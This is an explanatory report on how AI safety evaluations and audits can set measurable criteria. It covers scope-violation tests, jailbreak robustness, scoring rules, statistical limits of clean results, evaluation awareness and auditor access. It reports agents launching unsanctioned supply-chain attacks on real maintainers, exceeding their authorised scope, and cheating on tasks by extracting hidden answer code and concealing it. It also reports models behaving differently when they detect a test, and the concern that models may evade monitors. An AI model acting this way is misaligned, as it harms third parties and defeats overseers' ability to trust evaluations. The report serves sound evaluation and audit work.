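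The cost is useful to measure because it gives some idea of who could afford an attack. But the test conditions limit what can be inferred about real companies. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security staff watched the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the centre also said Zero Energy may be more secure than many live corporate networks. The test could therefore overstate the danger to a well-defended bank and understate it for a small firm with old computers.

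### What a model does when nobody asks

Capability tests don't measure what a model does without being asked. AISI tried to measure this after several incidents in which agents under test had attacked real third parties. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes the method. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker hides malicious code in software that the target uses.

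The researchers gave each model a difficult hacking challenge with a list of permitted targets. In each scenario, earlier attempts had failed, and somebody seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. Another AI model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the network, the websites and the people who maintained the software. The researchers ran each of 100 scenarios five times, with a limit of 200 turns, and switched off the classifiers OpenAI normally uses to block such activity.

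Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set of scenarios, never did. Some runs reached their limit while the model was still struggling to create a fake account, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

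The researchers wanted scenarios that were likely to bring out the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. The rates also depend heavily on the wording of the task. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most trouble, Souly and colleagues added one sentence: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. This more than sixfold drop is bigger than the gap between Astra and Sol in the main test.

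OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's figures: Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results could be right for the conditions tested. But if a standard required only "a low rate of out-of-scope actions", OpenAI could pass Astra on its own test and a critic could fail it on AISI's.

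*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives a strong reason not to rely on asking a model what it would do. The researchers studied a real incident in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code past a software maintainer who had nothing to do with AISI's test. In simulated replays, they added increasing evidence that the maintainer was a real person. With enough evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would do real harm, but it still attacked in every observed run with 16 added pieces of evidence. Five of the six other models also often attacked when they answered that it would hurt real people, although this gap between answers and behaviour was clear in only three models when the researchers asked a simpler question.

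The July incident also produced a rare real-world rate. AISI had run that challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of the runs (8%) an agent acted against real people or organisations. One challenge provides far too little data to validate a simulation, but if auditors collected such counts from many developers, they could start to check whether simulated rates predict real ones.

### Locks and the people who watch them

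Testers measure a safeguard by attacking it and recording how long it holds. AISI looks for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. The time its experts needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. A delay of several hours would discourage a casual attacker, but not a criminal group that can work on it for a week. Once someone posts a working jailbreak online, others can use it almost immediately.

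Expert hours may also stop being a good unit, because in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The attacker's access matters too. When AISI studied biological models that anyone can download, it found that removing dangerous material from the training data worked well, but the protection did not necessarily survive further training by a user. So a criterion for safeguards has to describe the attacker, including their skill, time, computing power and access.

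Measurements of organisational practice can also be misleading, even though an auditor can read the records. Suppose Company A's models misbehave 100 times in a month and its monitors catch 20% of the cases, while Company B's models misbehave 25 times and its monitors catch 80%. Both companies would report 20 incidents. An auditor can tell them apart by planting known cases, such as a harmless script that imitates an escaping agent, and measuring how many the monitors catch and how long staff take to respond.

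When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the incidents and that OpenAI had shared them. It added that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. Catching some incidents is weak evidence that a company will catch the next one in time. Within three weeks, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face despite the earlier warning signs. METR said that checking whether models are evading the monitors requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which a traditional test before release doesn't give.

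### Three scores from one test

The same METR evaluation shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. METR gives a model over 100 software tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates its "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

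GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR had to decide what to do with such runs. If a model solves four of ten tasks properly, cheats on three and fails three, its score is 40% when cheating counts as failure, 70% when it counts as success, and 57% (four out of seven) when the tester discards the cheating runs.

For the time horizon, the differences were much larger.

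| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other test scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

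The right scoring rule depends on what the auditor wants to know. A company that plans to hand its software projects to the model cares about work done without cheating, so cheating should count as failure. In an audit of cyber risk, however, a model that breaks into the test's hidden files has demonstrated a hacking skill, which a score of zero would hide. The standard should name the main scoring rule before anybody runs the test and require the auditor to also publish the results under the other rules.

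AISI has had the same problem as METR. The Decoder reports that all five models AISI checked for cheating in its cyber tests had tried it, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs.

### Does the test measure what it claims to?

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can observe intelligence or personality directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies it to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare their models. The paper divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric, each of which can go wrong separately. In one popular mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly.

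Twenty-nine expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no single accepted meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

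They also found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever material was easy to get. This can distort results in ways that are hard to spot. For example, the writers of an exam that bans calculators choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. If a benchmark reuses questions from that exam, a model could do well on them and still fail with larger numbers.

The review covered academic papers from 2018 to 2024 but not the private tests developers run for dangerous capabilities. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, so the review's figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest. But its main lesson still applies fully to safety standards, because they often rest on concepts at least as vague as harmlessness.

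To judge the construct validity of a virology quiz, an auditor can ask four questions. The first is whether the quiz covers everything that matters, and it doesn't, because it leaves out manual skill. The second is whether the setting resembles real life, and a quiz bears little resemblance to it. The third is whether scores rise with scores on similar tests, and not simply with general knowledge, which can be checked by comparing many models. The fourth is whether high scores predict the outcome that people care about.

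Nobody can answer the last question for a pandemic, but researchers can check one link at a time. Hong and colleagues tested the link between a model's quiz scores and a novice's success in the laboratory. They chose models with excellent quiz scores, but the participants who used them completed the core sequence no more often than the others. This suggests that quiz scores in 2025 were a poor guide to how much a model would help a novice.

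### One criterion, written out in full

A measurable criterion has to specify the quantity being measured, the test conditions, the scoring rule, the uncertainty, and what the result implies about the harm. Guidance on evaluation is moving in this direction. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a document in which an international network of government institutes advises evaluators to define their objective and to pay attention to the settings under which a model produces its answers and how they score those answers.

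A law or company policy might state, "The developer shall ensure that its AI agents do not exceed their authorised scope." An auditor could not test this requirement, because it doesn't define exceeding the scope, specify which tasks it covers, or set a limit on how often it may happen. A usable version, with illustrative numbers, might read as follows:

1. Quantity: The auditor measures the percentage of runs in which the agent takes at least one action that changes, enters or deceives a system, account or person outside the list of targets in its instructions.
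2. Test conditions: The auditor tests the exact version that the developer will release, with the tools that customers will have. The auditor draws 200 scenarios at random from a private pool of difficult tasks of the kind customers set, and runs each one five times, with a budget fixed in advance. Half the scenarios state outright that anything unlisted is out of scope. The auditor runs the whole set once with the developer's safeguards on and once with them off, and reports the results separately. Simulated tools replace every real system, and no run can reach the internet.
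3. Scoring rule: A run counts as a violation from the first outside action. It still counts if the attack fails, if the agent believes that its surroundings are simulated, or if an automated message has told it to proceed. Planning an attack does not count, but the auditor reports how often it happens. Two people score 100 of the transcripts without seeing the automated grader's verdicts, and the auditor reports how often the people and the grader disagree.
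4. Uncertainty: The auditor gives each rate with a 95% interval that allows for the similarity between runs of the same scenario. The developer meets the criterion if the top of the interval, with safeguards on, is below a limit that the standard-setter fixed before the test.
5. Inference to harm: The auditor states that the result estimates how often this version leaves its scope on similar tasks, and not how often it will cause damage. The developer searches its records of real use for the same behaviour. If the real rate is more than twice the top of the interval, the auditor withdraws the conclusion.

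Most of these details settle a problem that came up in a real test. In the ten most troublesome scenarios, Astra often asked for permission and received a stock reply telling it to use its best judgement. It treated this reply as approval in 44% of runs, which is why the scoring rule mentions automated messages. The rule about simulated surroundings follows advice from Järviniemi and colleagues to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model has said that its environment is simulated, partly because some models say the same thing in real use.

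The clause on uncertainty looks fussy, but it can decide the result. Suppose that the agent breaks the rule in 60 of 1,000 runs, or 6%. If all the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 4.5% to 7.5%. But a scenario that tempts the model once will probably tempt it again. If the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5, the effective number of runs is:

1,000 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 333

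The 4 is the number of other runs in each group of five. The interval widens to roughly 3.4% to 8.6%. If the limit were 8%, the developer would pass on the first calculation and fail on the second.

A criterion this long has drawbacks. It requires 2,000 runs, and if each cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, the total would be $336,000, not including the cost of reading the transcripts. It can also go out of date as developers give agents tools that the scenarios don't include. A developer could also argue that the pool of tasks is unfair, but that objection would be about something specific, which the standard-setter could change.

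### How it compares with STREAM

The closest thing to an existing template is STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 items in six groups and covers many of the same topics as the specimen.

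| Part of the criterion | What STREAM asks a developer to report | What STREAM leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The capability and threat in question, the number and type of test items, and an example | Which capabilities to test |
| Test conditions | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and how testers brought out the model's abilities | Whether to test with safeguards off |
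| Scoring rule | How the developer created and checked the marking scheme, and how well the graders agreed | What counts as a correct answer |
| Uncertainty | The number of runs and a measure of uncertainty | How much uncertainty is too much |
| Inference to harm | The overall conclusion, and which results would confirm it or prove it wrong | Whether the evidence justifies the conclusion |

McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM addresses how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could satisfy every item by describing a useless test in full detail. A STREAM score is therefore best treated as a measure of organisational practice, namely how openly a company reports its tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares this kind of openness in three model reports from spring 2025, before the standard came out.

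STREAM calls for several things that the specimen lacks. One is a comparison with human performance, or a reason for leaving it out. This comparison would help a reader judge whether a 6% violation rate is worse than that of human contractors. STREAM also calls for the report to state how long the developer had to interpret the results before releasing the model, and whether anybody involved disagreed about what they meant. An auditor could add both questions with very little extra work. Under STREAM, the developer may omit details that might help an attacker from the public report if an independent body, such as a government AI institute, sees them and publishes a statement confirming that it has.

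## How much does a test that finds nothing prove?

Auditors who test for severe harms often find nothing. Suppose an agent completes 300 tasks without leaving its authorised scope. Its observed failure rate is zero, but its true rate could still be one in 500, because an agent with that rate would complete 300 tasks without a failure more than half the time. The auditor can still calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be.

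### What 300 clean runs support

If the agent fails in a share p of its runs, the chance that any one run is clean is 1 − p. If the runs are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails 2% of the time has only about a 0.2% chance of 300 clean runs, so an auditor who sees such a record can safely rule that rate out. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance, which is far too high to rule out. By convention, statisticians draw the line at the rate that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

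(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

So 300 clean runs support the claim that the rate is below 1%, and supporting a claim of below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the Zero Energy network had a median cost of $168 each. At that price, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and 30,000 runs about $5 million.

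If a model shows no failures in 300 independent test runs, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate under those test conditions is below about 1%, or 3 divided by 300. Medical researchers call this calculation the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and warns that it can make some of them look more common than they are. The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate, so even a perfectly safe model can get no better result than "below 1%" from 300 runs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, and how many patients they studied for how long, whenever a trial found none. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients.

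The rule also assumes that runs are independent. Suppose an auditor runs 200 scenarios five times each and finds no failures in the 1,000 runs. If the runs are independent, the limit is 0.3%. But without any failures, the auditor cannot tell how strongly runs of the same scenario tend to pass or fail together. A cautious auditor would therefore count only the 200 scenarios, which gives a limit of 1.5%.

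Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that the worth of a safety benchmark depends on how common the harm is, and disagrees with critics who conclude from arithmetic like this that such benchmarks are close to worthless. Suppose a developer claims to have halved the rate of harmful answers and tests this on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. If the old rate was 1%, a clean result on all 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the claim is true as if nothing has changed. If the old rate was 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, which is very weak evidence. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot double the odds that the claim is true if the old rate was below about 1 in 70,000. For harms that rare, Kaur wants the field to stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

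### When the agent gets many tries

Many dangerous tasks have several steps. Testers often start the agent at each step in turn, because an agent that fails the first step would otherwise never get to try the later ones. Suppose a task has four steps and the agent fails all ten attempts at each.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses this record to calculate how many tries an agent can make in real use while its chance of completing the whole task stays below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The result is at least 169 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

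An agent with a 1 in 100 chance of success at each of four steps needs about 400 tries on average if it keeps its progress after a failure. If it has to start again each time, it needs about 100 million, because it must succeed four times in a row. Agents that can save files and notes will usually keep some of their progress. A criterion for such tasks should therefore specify how many tries it allows for and what progress the agent keeps after a failure.

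### Aircraft software had the same problem

Engineers met this limit decades ago in software that controls aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for about ten billion hours before failing, so testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

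Finding and fixing bugs does not solve the problem, because testing tends to find the bugs that appear most often first. For one program, Butler and Finelli projected that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much confidence in software a test without failures justifies. If the observer starts with no opinion about the software's reliability, then after 1,000 hours without a failure there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one. An even chance of a billion more hours requires a billion hours of testing. Anyone who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants an even chance of a million more must more or less believe the software is that reliable before the test begins.

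Computing has become much cheaper since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that very long simulated tests are now feasible, but point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the program that marks the results can be trusted. The same doubt arises in AI testing, where a second model often marks the results.

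Littlewood and Strigini also deny that they set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, as some readers had assumed. What an engineer can claim depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. If the evidence can't show that a system meets a safety requirement, people can decline to deploy it, deploy it with limited confidence, or openly accept a weaker requirement, at least at first. Littlewood and Strigini treat accepting a weaker requirement as a political decision about acceptable risk, which is better than overstating the technical evidence.

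AI auditors have an advantage over flight software testers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and many of their targets are far less strict than a failure rate of one in a billion. But an AI model, unlike flight software, may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

### How a clean result should change a belief

When an auditor wants to know whether a model has a dangerous property at all, such as a hidden ability to evade monitoring, the key measure is the test's detection rate. This is the chance that the test reveals the property if the model has it.

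Suppose that experts put the chance of the property at 10% before the test, and that the test never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the property. A test that detects 70% of cases would catch 70 of them and miss 30. The 900 harmless models would also pass, so 30 of the 930 clean results, or 3.2%, would be wrong. If the test detects only 30% of cases, it misses 70, and 70 of 970 clean results, or 7.2%, are wrong. In general, for a prior probability q and a detection rate d:

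remaining probability = q(1 − d) ÷ [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)]

The weaker test has barely lowered the experts' estimate from the original 10%. A test would have to catch about 99.1% of cases to bring the probability down to one in 1,000.

More tests help if they can catch what the earlier ones missed. Two independent tests that each detect 70% of cases would, if both found nothing, leave about a 1% probability that the model has the property. If both tests miss the property for the same reason, the second adds nothing. Detection also depends on the number of runs: 300 runs have about a 95% chance of revealing something the model does 1% of the time, but only a 3% chance of revealing something it does once in 10,000 runs.

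How much a failed attack campaign proves also depends on its false alarm rate, which is how often it succeeds against safe models. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails on a single try, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed benchmark, for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 prompts. If it succeeds against 90% of both, its failure is no evidence of safety. Developers who publish only the share of attacks that succeeded therefore leave out the false alarm rate, which readers also need. Kaur works at a security vendor's lab, which may benefit from the case for skilled attackers, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

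### How could an auditor know the detection rate?

The most direct way to estimate a safety test's detection rate is to plant known cases. Engineers could train ten models to have a hidden ability, mix them with ordinary ones, and see how many the test catches. If it catches seven, the best estimate is 70%, but the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 93%. In the example above, the probability left after a clean result could be anywhere from 0.7% to 6.8%. A planted ability may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training, in which case even this range is too optimistic.

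When a fault emerges after a model's release, auditors can also check whether the earlier tests should have caught it. This method leaves out faults that nobody has noticed yet, so it too tends to overstate the share of faults that the tests catch. Until better figures exist, an auditor who reports a clean result could give the probability that a fault remains under several assumed detection rates, and explain why they think some rates are more likely than others.

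### Why a test misses what is there

The simplest reason a test can miss a capability is weak elicitation, meaning the testers did too little to bring it out. They may have written poor prompts, given the model too few tools or run out of time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release and narrowed its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says at least 20 business days are often necessary.

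Extra time does not guarantee that an audit will find a problem either. Anthropic acknowledges that differences between models in its own audits may be partly due to not finding the version of the test most likely to trigger the problem.

A model can also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In an early case reported by Fortune (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 said during a clumsy test for political flattery that it thought it was being tested. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* covers a larger study by researchers from the MATS programme and Apollo Research, which used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and found that leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real use. NPR quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who believes that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where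 models think nobody is watching.

Evaluation awareness also invalidates the rule of three. If a model behaves well in 30,000 runs because it has recognised the test, all 30,000 results have the same cause. They show very little about how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and more runs of the same kind would not help.

How worried an auditor should be depends partly on why a model might behave differently in tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks to pursue some long-term goal. That makes a deliberate plan to fool auditors less likely for now. But a model could also behave unusually well in tests without any plan, because it learned in training that good behaviour is rewarded in situations that look like tests.

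Even if a model doesn't recognize that it is being tested, real use may differ from the test. AISI studied how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI, and found their questions far more diverse than machine-generated ones. Tests built on machine-written questions will therefore underestimate how much users vary. The test by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues likewise depends on an assumption it cannot check, that an agent succeeds no more often in real use than it did from the testers' prepared starting points.

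### Models that recognise the person asking

Models may also react to who is asking. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes the email address of the user's account in the text the model reads. An August 2026 study from the nonprofit AI lab Transluce, *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues), examined whether this affects how models respond.

The researchers compiled a list of 280 users in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers; invented people with the same employers; celebrities outside AI; and ordinary Americans. Claude received each user's name, email address and occupation, then 100 items from each of four tasks in which the user's identity should not matter. It had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to a borderline harmful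 request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the grading task, and Claude Sonnet 5 did the other three.

The average effects were small. Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident with well-known AI people than with ordinary users that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident that it would solve the problems. It also gave grades 0.11 points lower out of 10. On average, it refused both groups equally often.

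A few individuals produced much bigger changes. When the user was identified as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, the model's reported confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. With the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to do so. The researchers then tested Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. Reported confidence was lower than with ordinary users in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

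In the main experiment, the models mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning in only 0.84% of trials. GLM-4.6, an older model, had done so in 64% of its reasoning, but the latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3% and still changed their answers. An auditor who searches the reasoning for signs that a model recognized the user will therefore miss most cases.

Shifts of one or two points would not overturn many audit conclusions, and a model that sounds less confident is not necessarily hiding an ability. But the study shows that a result can depend on something the testers never thought to vary. An auditor could guard against this with little extra work by repeating part of the test with ordinary names and private email addresses. If the results differ, the auditor should report both.

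### Should auditors sample real use?

If models behave differently in tests, auditors could look at what they do outside tests. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports two opposing views. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks nobody can trust test environments alone and wants auditors to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its study, objects that sampling random interactions "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

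Steinhardt's objection is decisive for rare and severe harms. A random sample of 30,000 conversations, all harmless, supports the claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 are harmful, but it may not include anyone who tried to build a weapon. If a sample does include such a person, the audit has come too late to prevent that attempt. There may also be few conversations to sample before a model's release, although the developer's staff will often have used it for weeks.

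Chiodo's proposal works better as a check on the tests. If an agent leaves its scope in 1% of test runs and 4% of sampled real tasks, the auditor knows that the test underestimates how often this happens in real use. More testing in the same environment would not have shown that. Sampling raises a privacy problem, since somebody has to read what users wrote. The grader must also be able to notice harm in an ordinary conversation.

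### What better access adds

An auditor can sometimes raise the detection rate by looking inside the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three degrees of access to a model:

- With black-box access, testers can only send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning. They can still learn a good deal more if the developer switches off the refusals and filters.
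- With grey-box access, they also see some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. These make measurements less noisy.
- With white-box access, they can examine everything and train the model further, which may bring out abilities that it doesn't show when asked.

Testers also need information and time. If they know how the developer trained and tested the model, they can look for what the developer missed. Time has often been short. Apollo Research and AISI, for example, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chiodo thinks auditors also need access to staff, because an auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them "can't get anything done".

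In the earlier example, if deeper access raised the detection rate from 30% to 70%, the probability of a problem after a clean result would fall from 7.2% to 3.2%. The actual gain will vary by test, and planted cases would be a good way to measure it. Deeper access can also reduce false alarms, since testers can rerun a test that gave a surprising result and find the cause.

Developers have real reasons to hesitate before giving evaluators more access. An evaluator who can switch off the safeguards could leak a method for getting past them, and supervising outsiders takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can handle most of these problems with restricted interfaces, confidentiality agreements and secure rooms. They suggest black-box access for minor updates and white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the result. The EU's Code of Practice asks only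 for "appropriate" access, so developers and evaluators can disagree about how much it requires.

### Four levels of assurance

A reader needs to know how much access auditors had and how much effort they put in to reach a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this. The dates in the last column are their January 2026 estimates.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor takes on trust | A conclusion it permits | Feasible? |
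|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks or months with one system; black-box access; some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says | "We tested for three weeks and found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks" | Yes |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; grey-box access to important systems; test logs, incident records and staff from several departments | That the areas sampled are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | "We reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure" | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
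| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; white-box access to every model; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | "No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size" | Not yet; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous checks of hardware and tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections by separate teams | That nobody has a wholly new way to cheat | "The company kept to the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them" | Not yet; perhaps late 2027 |

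At AAL-1, the auditor can find obvious faults, such as a model that writes working attack code under standard tests. The auditor will probably miss abilities that take skilled elicitation to reveal, and systems that the company doesn't mention. Brundage and colleagues admit that some other professions would not call work at this level an audit, but they recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They estimate, very roughly, that the work costs $300,000 to $600,000.

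AAL-2 is the proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers and costs $1 million or more. The auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, checks that customers use the same model the auditor tested, and looks for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting. It might have revealed the warning signs that OpenAI missed before July 2026, since the auditor would see incident records and interview security staff. A company determined to hide a system could probably still hide it.

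The two highest levels are meant to deal with that kind of deception. At AAL-3, somebody other than the audited company has to pay the auditors, and an oversight body can inspect their work. AAL-4 is for cases where the parties have strong reasons to distrust each other, such as an agreement between the United States and China. Each could cost several million dollars a year, and both depend on technology that isn't ready, such as a reliable way to account for all the computing power a company uses. According to NPR, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would have employee-like access. This is closer to AAL-3 than a few weeks of black-box testing, but AAL-3 requires more than access.

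The assurance levels mostly measure how far the auditor has to trust the company. They do not change how low a failure rate a clean test can support. From 300 clean runs alone, even an auditor with full access to every model can claim a failure rate below 1% but not much lower. The report should therefore state the assurance level and the statistical limit separately, so that nobody takes "high assurance" to mean "very low risk".

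### When a finding expires

A correct conclusion can become misleading within days, because developers keep changing their models, the software around them and the safeguards. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same problem with repaired software. A repair can introduce a fault worse than the original, and the main way to gain confidence in it is to run the software again for a long time. If a developer retrains an agent after 300 clean runs, the auditor cannot apply "below 1%" to the new version without 300 new clean runs or a good reason to think that the change could not have affected the behaviour.

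Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. For an agent's conduct, the conditions might look like this:

| The finding assumes that | It lapses when |
|---|---|
| Customers use the version that the auditor tested | The developer retrains the model |
| The agent has only the tools it had in the test | The developer adds a tool, such as access to email |
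| The safeguards are as strong as they were in the test | Somebody publishes a working way round them |
| Real use resembles the test | Violations in real use exceed the limit in the report |
| The testers brought out the model's full ability | A new method gets much better results from the same model |
| The evidence is recent | Six months have passed |

The six-month period is arbitrary, but a fixed date helps guard against changes that nobody reports. When a finding lapses, the evidence no longer applies, but the developer has not failed the audit. The auditor should mark the finding as lapsed wherever the original report appears, because a bank that bought the model in March may not hear about a change in May.

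Strict conditions could make a finding almost useless. If a full test takes 20 business days and the developer changes the model every two weeks, each result will be out of date before the auditor has finished. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing things that change slowly, such as how the company is run, at regular intervals, and automatically monitoring those that change quickly. A major release or a serious incident would trigger a new review. For small updates, the auditor could rerun a short, fixed set of private tests on the old and new versions and order a full retest if the results differ. The developer would need to keep the old version available.

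## Where should the pass mark be set?

Suppose an auditor has shown, with 95% confidence, that an agent leaves its authorised scope in fewer than 1% of runs. Somebody must still decide how often is too often before that result can count as a pass or a fail. Older industries often set the limit using a number that engineers can trace to deaths or damage, while AI companies mostly base theirs on what a model can do.

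The table shows three kinds of pass mark, with invented examples.

| Pass mark | Example | What an auditor has to check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit on risk | The yearly chance that the model leads to an attack killing 1,000 people stays below one in a million | The estimated likelihood and size of the harm | Nobody can estimate these reliably yet |
| Capability threshold | Once a model can take over a defended test network unaided, the developer needs stronger safeguards before release | Test results and safeguards | The line may not match any particular level of risk |
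| Limit on added risk | The model adds no more than 0.01 successful attacks a year | The estimated risk with and without the model | The answer depends on what "without the model" means |

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare risk limits with capability thresholds and treat added risk as one way to express a risk limit. They also discuss the computing power used in training, which the EU's AI Act relies on to identify models that may pose systemic risk. Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, so they would use it just to decide which models deserve a closer look.

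### Limiting the risk itself

American aviation rules say that a failure that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries use a pair of limits like this. Between the limits, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

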